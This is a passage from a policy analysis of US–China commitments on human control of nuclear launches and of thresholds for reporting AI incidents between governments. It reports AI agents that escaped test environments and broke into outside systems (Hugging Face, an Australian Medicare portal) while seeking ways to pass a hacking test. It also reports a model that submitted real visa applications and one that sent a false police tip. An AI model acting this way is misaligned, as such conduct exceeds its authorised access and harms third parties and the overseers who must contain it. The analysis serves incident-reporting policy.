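Next, computers combine the reports from many sensors into one picture, a process called **data fusion**. An error here can turn weak evidence into near certainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers think the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. A sensor catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet nights. If it sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

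(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

If a second, independent sensor with the same record also sounds an alarm, the chance that the alarm is real rises to about 99%. But if both sensors use the same recognition software, the same odd cloud may trigger false alarms in both, and the true figure could still be close to 9%. A program that combines their readings as if they were independent will still display 99%, leaving the president in full control of the launch decision but badly misinformed.

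Targeting begins long before a crisis. Programs can search satellite images for mobile missile launchers and suggest which weapons to aim at them. A human approves the plan, but software has chosen much of what is in it. If Chinese commanders come to believe that American software can find their launchers, they have a reason to fire before they lose them. The Lima agreement does not limit such searches, and it is hard to see how either government could stop the other from analysing images.

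**Decision aids** present the situation and the options to the leader. A program might estimate the enemy's intentions, predict casualties for each response and rank the responses. The order of the list, any option it leaves out and the countdown beside it could all affect what a frightened leader chooses in six minutes. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The operators made the decision to fire, but they had little time and trusted the system, which had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile.

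Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in 2026 that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He added that China's military wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its opponents. The American side has similar plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said a few weeks before Lima that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

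The Lima sentence also does not cover outside **attacks on command systems**. It does not forbid either government to use AI to break into the other's command networks, and it does nothing about a program that gets in by accident. Suppose the runaway American agent had broken into the network of a contractor that maintains Chinese warning radars instead of the hospital in Chengdu. If screens in a command post then went blank, Chinese officers could take it for the start of a first strike, because an enemy planning one would want to blind them first.

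The sentence also does not require a human at any step after a leader decides, when staff have to check the order, send it and carry it out. It does not define "control" or specify which human must have it, so a junior officer who holds authority to launch because his superiors are dead would satisfy the requirement.

Most of these gaps were probably needed to reach an agreement. Neither military would give up AI in early warning, and a ban might do harm if the software reduces false alarms. The two governments could have copied the Western phrase "informing and executing", which calls for human involvement in those stages but still allows AI in them. That would have committed China to more, though still not to anything very precise.

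### Is one sentence worth having?

Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. His longer-term worry was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters, describing the agreement as a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety.

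The two governments were slow to build on the Lima commitment. Sullivan had no assurance that the Trump administration would take it up, and the Geneva talks on AI lapsed two months later. No published agreement has since extended the commitment to early warning or any of the other stages. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 might count as the next step, but Bessent did not connect it to Lima in the remarks that news agencies quoted. Still, neither government seems to have disowned the commitment, even after a change of US president. Standing by it requires little of them, but many US–China undertakings have not lasted as long.

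Sceptics say the two presidents promised not to do something neither was going to do, and Sullivan came close to conceding this. The criticism is mostly right about 2024, but automating a launch is not an absurd idea. The Soviet Union built a largely automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. People still had to turn the keys. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an AI-based equivalent because faster missiles gave a president less time to respond. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI.

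The pressure that Lowther and McGiffin described has grown in China too. According to the Pentagon, China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones land. A promise that barely constrained China in 2024 could therefore become a real restraint in the 2030s. A Chinese officer who opposed automation could cite Xi's own words, which have great authority in the PLA, though there is no public evidence that anyone has needed to.

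The harder objection is that nobody can verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a launch system waits for a human decision, and a software update can change that overnight. Inspectors would need access to each country's most secret networks, which no plausible agreement would provide.

How much the lack of verification matters depends on whether anyone would gain by cheating. A government that wants an automatic system to deter an attack has to let its enemy know about the system, which would reveal that it had broken the agreement. This argument is not conclusive. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret for years, perhaps because the system's main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not need to launch in haste. Still, handing the launch decision to a machine is dangerous first of all to the country that does it. Cheating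 on limits to targeting software would be far more tempting, so the lack of verification would be a much bigger problem there.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). He added that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, The Straits Times reported, he said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

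One of these promises covers any military decision, including a drone choosing its route or a ship's gun shooting down a missile, while the others cover only major actions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, adopts the narrower reading, which is more believable because both militaries already use weapons that react faster than people can. But nobody has said what "major" means. A blockade of Taiwan surely qualifies, and a cyberattack on a power network or a drone swarm that sinks one patrol boat might.

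"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence. A commander who switches on a swarm in the morning is involved in everything it does that afternoon. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than Lima did, but sets a lower standard of human authority over each.

It is also much less certain that China agreed to it. As VOA noted, the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should guard against the technology's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions, and it records what Xi called for rather than something the two men agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling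 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does record an agreement on another matter, stating that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

Bessent was in Shenzhen and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he probably did not invent the exchange. Xi may have made his general point about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have given it a military meaning that at least the Americans intended. China has not publicly contradicted him. But a Chinese diplomat who wanted to avoid the commitment could truthfully say that his government never announced it, which Chinese diplomats could not say after Lima.

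Trump's own remarks were vaguer. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes him telling journalists that he and Xi would put "joint guardrails" in place. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details before publication. The report also says that Hegseth had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command does not break a promise to keep humans involved, but it will have to decide what the promise requires of a drone operator, and so far it has no text to work from. Congress has not passed either of the two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI.

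### The declaration with Russia and a vote at the United Nations

The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November, does not mention AI or human control. The full text that Xinhua released has four points. Three cover UN reform, fuel supplies and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

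That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI in early warning, and Russia's presence would be useful because Russia inherited Perimeter, but the leaders set no date for the talks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, welcomed the line about nuclear war but told them that "we need much more than rhetoric".

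In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. All the Lima accounts mention these resolutions, but they deal with civilian uses. Late in 2025, the General Assembly adopted a more relevant resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It called for such systems to stay under human control and oversight. A large majority supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote suggests that Washington would rather make this promise in its own words than let other countries write rules for its command systems. It does not show that Washington wants to automate a launch, because US policy already requires a human in the loop.

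### What the promise does in a crisis

In the Lima sentence, each government told the other to expect that any nuclear launch will be a human decision, and either can refer to that if it sees something alarming. But the sentence doesn't require them to report anything. The US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 is an example of a duty to report. Besides notices about accidents and unidentified objects, it required each side to tell the other immediately about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Under a similar rule, Chinese officers with blank radar screens would have to tell Washington, which might learn about its runaway agent from them. The United States and China have no such agreement, and neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's version of Shenzhen names an office to call.

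A promise of human control could make an accident look worse if the two countries have no way to explain what happened. Suppose a faulty American patrol drone fires on a Chinese coastguard ship and kills several sailors. Washington says the software malfunctioned. Officials in Beijing remember that the Americans promised to keep a human involved in major military actions, and they conclude that either the promise was false or a human gave the order. An American officer who wanted to offer the drone's records that night would have to request a call on the Defense Telephone Link and wait for the Chinese defense ministry to agree.

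## Which AI incidents should be reported to the other side

Bessent has promised a channel for serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), but neither government has published a reporting threshold. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital would surely count. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu raised less obvious cases: a stolen model, an AI-assisted hack, and a market crash.

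### Too many notices or too few

AI agents often look for unintended shortcuts during testing, so a low reporting threshold would produce many trivial notices. Each notice would also reveal something about a company's model, such as what it can do and which safeguards failed. A high threshold would reveal less of this information, but the first notice may arrive after an incident has caused serious harm, such as forcing a hospital to close.

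The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled several routine notices a day, so the number of messages is not a problem in itself. But people overlook an urgent warning when it looks like a routine notice.

Let *p* be the chance that an event matters to the other country, *B* the value of a timely warning if it does, and *C* the burden of sending a notice. A sender who cared equally about both countries would send a notice whenever *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. If *B* is 200 times *C* (an invented figure), the sender should send a notice when the chance is above 1 in 200.

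But the other country gets most of the benefit of a report, while the sender bears the embarrassment and the loss of secrets. A government that counts only a tenth of the benefit will wait until the chance is 1 in 20. Left to themselves, both governments will therefore tend to report too little. This is a reason to agree on a threshold in advance.

### Five classes of incident

| Class | Example | Reason to report | Difficulty |
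|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acting without authorisation on foreign systems | The intrusion into the Chengdu hospital | The victim may take it for an attack | The developer may not know where the agent has been |
| Accidental harm to critical infrastructure | Faulty AI software cuts a city's power | Other users of the software may be next | Power cuts have many causes |
| Theft or escape of a model | Criminals copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nobody can recall the copies | The thief may be the other government |
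| Misuse by non-state groups | A gang uses a model to prepare a cyber or biological attack | Both countries are possible targets | A warning may expose an intelligence source |
| Failure in a military system | A patrol drone fires on a coastguard ship | The other side may retaliate | The notice reveals a weakness in a weapon |

Bessent said the talks could cover two of these classes, uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests a similar list of cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. The CISS commentary from Tsinghua recommends a taxonomy that also covers misuse and malfunction but adds systemic risks.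 Systemic risks usually build up slowly, so they suit a regular meeting better than an urgent notice.

Three American analysts suggested triggers for notification to VOA in 2026. Paul Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says news of anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

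Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. If an American AI agent copied files from a Chinese ministry and damaged nothing, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Yet Chinese officials who discovered the copying might well suspect espionage. Chan's test measures damage, which is a poor predictor of how alarmed the victim will be.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident narrowly, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They include theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders, but leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria because officials can rarely determine it when they first assess an event. The two positions are compatible if officials send the first notice before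 they know who was responsible, and move the case to another channel if it turns out to be an attack. A government could abuse that rule by presenting an attack as an accident.

Military failures are the hardest incidents to assign to a channel. An American officer would not want to explain a drone's targeting fault to the PLA through a civilian office, and a civilian office could not order the other drones to land. Godek and Elmgren recommend adapting the existing defence communication lines for military AI in the physical world. In Lawfare, Ruhl goes further and suggests advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, modelled on the missile-launch notices in the 1971 agreement. Both governments would then have to disclose their plans, which they may be reluctant to do while racing to build the same technology.

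### How the 1986 nuclear convention decides

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers radioactive releases that could matter for safety in another country. It applies only to listed facilities and activities, such as a reactor or a shipment of nuclear fuel, whether they belong to the state or to a company under its jurisdiction. A government must warn its neighbours if a release is likely and might cross a border, even if no one has been hurt yet. It must send the basic facts immediately. The suspected cause, the expected spread and the protective measures follow promptly, as far as the government knows them, with updates at intervals. Each state must also keep a point of contact available at all times. These rules let a duty officer report an accident without understanding it, and the same approach would suit incidents involving a runaway AI agent.

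The convention's list does not include nuclear weapons, but states may voluntarily report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. China signed the convention on 26 September 1986, the day it opened for signature. IAEA records show that it accepted provisional application at once because nuclear safety was urgent. China has therefore accepted a binding duty to notify where it thought the danger warranted one.

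The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had set off radiation alarms.

Japan did much better in 2011. It told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March, the day of the earthquake and tsunami, but the information that followed was slow and incomplete. The plant had lost power to many of its instruments, so the operator did not know the state of its reactors, and it did not confirm until May that fuel had melted. Officials gave forecasts of the radioactive plume to the US military on 14 March, nine days before they published them. In April the operator released contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had consulted it.

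A less clear case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. The most likely source was in the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government reported an accident. The amounts were small, so a government could have argued that they did not matter for safety. The convention gives no figure for "significance" and leaves each government to judge whether its own accident is significant.

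### The four questions for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations of 2005 are a binding agreement under which countries tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about health emergencies that might spread. Governments must always report four diseases, which the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* lists as smallpox, polio, new subtypes of human influenza, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

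For other events, officials work through four questions in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, which is Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government must report an event if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, it reassesses when more information arrives. According to WHO, the questions also apply to events of unknown cause, so a government cannot delay the assessment until its laboratories identify the cause.

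The government must send its notice within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, as WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains. Under the regulations, countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and WHO (2023) lists proposals from the United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia to add that limit to the notification rule itself.

SARS prompted much of this design. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and China reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report a new kind of pneumonia. China also treated information about outbreaks as a state secret until the health ministry released it. In April, after a military doctor accused the government of hiding cases, it raised Beijing's official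 count from 37 to 339.

The new rules worked quickly in April 2009, when the United States told WHO about two children in California with a new strain of influenza one day after confirming the second case. New subtypes of influenza are on the short list, so officials had little to debate.

Reporting went less well for COVID-19. Doctors in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases to local officials on 27 December 2019. The city's health commission published a statement on its website on the 31st, and WHO's China office found it there. WHO asked for details on 1 January and received them on the 3rd, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause met at least the first two criteria, so the reporting threshold was low enough. But Wuhan police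 were reprimanding doctors for spreading rumours, and local officials had reasons not to report bad news to their superiors.

Governments that report early may also suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. An American company whose AI agent escaped might similarly expect China to ban its products if the US reported the incident.

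Governments reported late in these cases because the event was not on a list of reportable events, the information was secret, local officials feared punishment, or nobody had the facts. A better threshold fixes only the first problem. It can help a little with the others, because an official who has answered yes to both threshold questions can cite a rule when a superior prefers silence.

### An illustrative test for AI

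The following test is an illustration on the Annex 2 pattern, and neither government has proposed it. It begins with events that a government would report at once, whatever the harm:

- An AI system is operating outside its developer's control on computers beyond the developer's own network.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a model that both governments have listed as dangerous, or the model has copied itself out.
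- An AI system has interfered with nuclear command or early-warning systems.

Gomez and colleagues also call for immediate escalation when a model's weights are stolen, when a developer loses control of a model, or when a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that a developer who sees such an event is unlikely to see the harm it causes later, so a rule that requires confirmed harm would trigger a report too late. They find such rules in existing law. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

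For any other event, officials would ask four questions:

1. Has it caused serious harm, or would it do so if it continued?
2. Did the system behave in a way that its developer did not expect or cannot explain?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will reach people or computers in the other country?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate act?

Officials would have to send a notice if they answered yes to at least two questions, including the third or fourth. Without that last condition, faulty diagnostic software at an American hospital could trigger a notice to Beijing. Officials would have 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to send the notice. The last question replaces the one about travel and trade restrictions, since both concern how other governments are likely to react.

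"Serious" is still vague. The European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms set numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two member states. They also require firms to count related incidents with the same cause together, so that a company cannot stay below the threshold by counting each small failure separately. American and Chinese officials could agree on similar figures, though an official with half an hour to decide may not know how many people an agent has affected.

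### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, to look for material that would help them pass. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

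Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked the company whether it had been affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. It made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten days, counting from the intrusion.

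The table applies the illustrative test to what people knew on each date, using the chronology in OpenAI's technical report and Willison's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced an alarm to agents misusing an internal server, and let the test continue | One yes (unexpected): reassess |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of the server, and shut it down | One yes: reassess |
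| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by agents of unknown origin | Two yeses (serious, may spread): notify by 19 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible | Outside the developer's control: notify at once |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | China could read the news |

A notice on 20 July would have told Beijing about the incident roughly a day before the newspapers did. The earlier notice would have been awkward to write, because American officials could have said only that unidentified agents had attacked an American company, and Chinese officials might have taken this as an accusation.

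Other thresholds give different answers for the same event.

| Threshold | Notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo's: unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Yes | An agent broke into an American company |
| Chan's: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No physical damage, and no large losses reported |
| Elmgren and Koh's: danger needing an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not | A few companies could contain it |
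| The American proposal of September: a national security event | Unclear | It depends on who decides |
| The 1986 convention's, adapted: may cross a border and matter for safety there | Arguable | The agents were on the open internet for days |
| Gomez and colleagues': loss of developer control | Yes | The agents had left the test environment |

The Hugging Face intrusion would thus fail two of the six tests and might fail two more. This is not necessarily a flaw in the stricter tests. The developer and the main victim were both American, and a message to Beijing might have done little more than let Chinese companies that share models on Hugging Face check their accounts.

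The answer changes if the victim is Chinese. If the agents had broken into ModelScope, the model-sharing platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba, all four answers would be yes. Chinese investigators would have had nine days, from 11 to 20 July, to study an intrusion from American computers before anyone in the United States could explain it. Chan's test might still not require a notice, because the damage would be no greater than it was at Hugging Face. A threshold based only on harm is therefore too high for an arrangement meant to prevent misreading.

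Gomez and colleagues applied their eight criteria to ten real incidents. They judged that five needed international coordination, two warranted only an alert, and three needed no international response. One of the five was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude. An international body might usefully coordinate a response, but a notice from Washington to Beijing would be an accusation, like the American warning to Moscow about election interference in 2016.

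The people who designed the criteria also ran the test, and they chose incidents that were already well documented. The test gives some idea of which incidents the criteria would miss, but not of how many trivial notices they would produce in an ordinary month.

### Near misses inside a laboratory

OpenAI had several warnings before July. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to get around its network restrictions. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. After staff discovered the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI changed its controls and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

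Reporting such events could help other laboratories, which may have the same weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Chinese companies test agents too, and a description of what went wrong in May might have led one of them to check its own network. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame for the same reason. Near misses are also easier to admit than disasters, so officials could use them to practise reporting incidents. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses.

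The case against notifying the other side is strongest when the incident is recent. A notice to Beijing on 5 July would have described the hacking ability of an unreleased American model and a software flaw that OpenAI did not report to the manufacturer until the next day. Chinese intelligence could have used both, and the United States could exploit a Chinese notice in the same way. A rule that covered every failed attempt would also bring back the flood of trivial messages, and companies might look less hard for problems they would have to report to a rival government. Aviation's no-blame principle helps with that reluctance, but neither Washington nor Beijing could trust the other to observe it.

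Near misses that stay inside the laboratory are therefore better discussed at a regular meeting some weeks later, once the flaw is fixed, with the model's abilities described in general terms. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents.

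An event stops being internal when the system reaches computers that its developer does not control, even in the same country, because national borders do not stop an agent on the internet. Under that rule, the agents' activity on 26 May would already have required a notice. That day, some of them used other people's exposed credentials to set up a small project on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the project to the July attack. Beijing would have received a warning about something that did no known damage. Whether such false alarms are tolerable depends on how often they happen, and only the companies have the records to determine that.

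## How a report travels from a company to the other government

A notice between the US and China about an escaped AI agent depends on the sending country's domestic rules for what companies must report, to whom and how fast.

### California and New York

California's duty is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

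- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt.

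The American company would have to report the incident if the runaway agent closed the emergency ward in Chengdu and caused a patient's death. If every patient reached another hospital safely, the company probably wouldn't have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. When a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger, the deadline shortens to 24 hours, and the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. For a hospital in China, the FBI seems the most likely choice, but the company has to determine that itself under the law.

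California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and there is no deadline if it does. It must first give serious weight to trade secrets and national security. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The law also protects employees responsible for these risks if they take a serious concern to a federal authority, so federal officials might learn of a problem from an employee before the state tells them.

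New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident as in California and a similar 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

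Both states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally (IRMI lists these items for New York). An official writing to Beijing would also need to know which servers the agent was using and whether anyone had stopped it, but neither state's form has to include those questions.

### Washington's demand for immediate reports

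At the federal level, companies face a demand that has not yet become a rule. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Soon afterwards Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but, when that form failed to load, found the real one online and used it.

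The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the article mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026)). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is designing the process companies would use to alert federal officials.

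NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance in the same month. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. This definition is much broader than California's because it doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. But Hoefer notes that it excludes cases caused mainly by an outside attacker, for example through prompt injection. That distinction makes sense for researchers, but in the first hour a company may not know whether someone hijacked its agent, and Chinese officials would want the warning either way.

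Congress had not filled the gap by the beginning of December. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, including stolen weights and attempts to evade human oversight, even if they hurt nobody (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports and would replace state safety laws for frontier models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its two sponsors was still rewriting it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both bills expire in early January, when a new Congress takes over.

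A federal rule could also let companies meet federal, California and New York requirements with a single report to Washington. California can accept reports under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and New York's new office will be able to approve federal standards too, according to Davis Polk.

Of all these recipients, the task force has the best access to the officials who would contact Beijing. Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, and the group's leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But none of the four leaders named in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* comes from Bessent's Treasury, so someone would still have to take the report to him.

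### China's faster rules for networks

China requires companies to report incidents within hours, while California allows days, but China's strictest deadlines concern damaged networks. Under rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in force since 1 November 2025, network operators must report any incident in the top three of four severity grades. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell both their supervising ministry and the police. For incidents in the top two grades, that ministry has another half hour to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Most other companies have four hours to tell their provincial cyberspace office, which has one more hour to alert the CAC about the most serious incidents.

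Under these rules, China's national officials would hear about a serious enough intrusion in Chengdu within 90 minutes if the hospital counted as critical infrastructure, and within five hours if it didn't. The American company might have 15 days to tell California what its agent had done, so Chinese officials could know about the intrusion days before California learned of the agent's role.

The rules work less well in the other direction. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into a power company in Texas, the laboratory would not clearly have an incident to report, because its own network could still be running normally. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to tell the authorities about illegal content and about customers who use their services for illegal activity. But those rules apply only to systems that a company offers to the public in China, so they don't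 cover an agent in an internal test.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety, but as guidance for governments rather than a reporting rule for companies. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control and misuse and introduces risk grades. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of the risks from advanced models. Neither document sets a clear deadline for a developer to report that its own agent has escaped.

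| Rule | What it covers | Company's deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | AI models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Department of Financial Services for ordinary reports |
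| US task force's demand, October 2026 | AI models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still being designed |
| Moran's bill, not passed | AI models | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| China's cyber incident rules, in force | Networks | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Responsible ministry and police, or provincial cyberspace office |
| China's generative AI rules, in force | Public AI services | No fixed number of hours | The relevant authorities |

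Once a report reached Beijing, several ministries would probably want to be consulted before anyone told Washington. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would know about the network, the Ministry of Public Security would look for the culprit, and the Ministry of State Security would ask what the message revealed. The industry ministry handles technical standards. The Foreign Ministry would care about the wording, but it cannot give orders to the other ministries.

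Asia Society expects assessments from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to reach the top leaders quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it. But He Lifeng, who talks to the US side, handles finance and trade, so in China, as in the United States, the people who receive the reports do not work for the person who talks to the other government.

### The Medicare break-in, day by day

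Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

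| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The Australian government received its first notice, an email, 83 days after the break-in. The usual dates, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is the American date of the break-in and the second is the Australian date of the email.

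Detection took up to two-thirds of that time. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so apparently nobody had noticed it when it happened. Detection also took up most of the delay in another case that Hoefer describes. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October.

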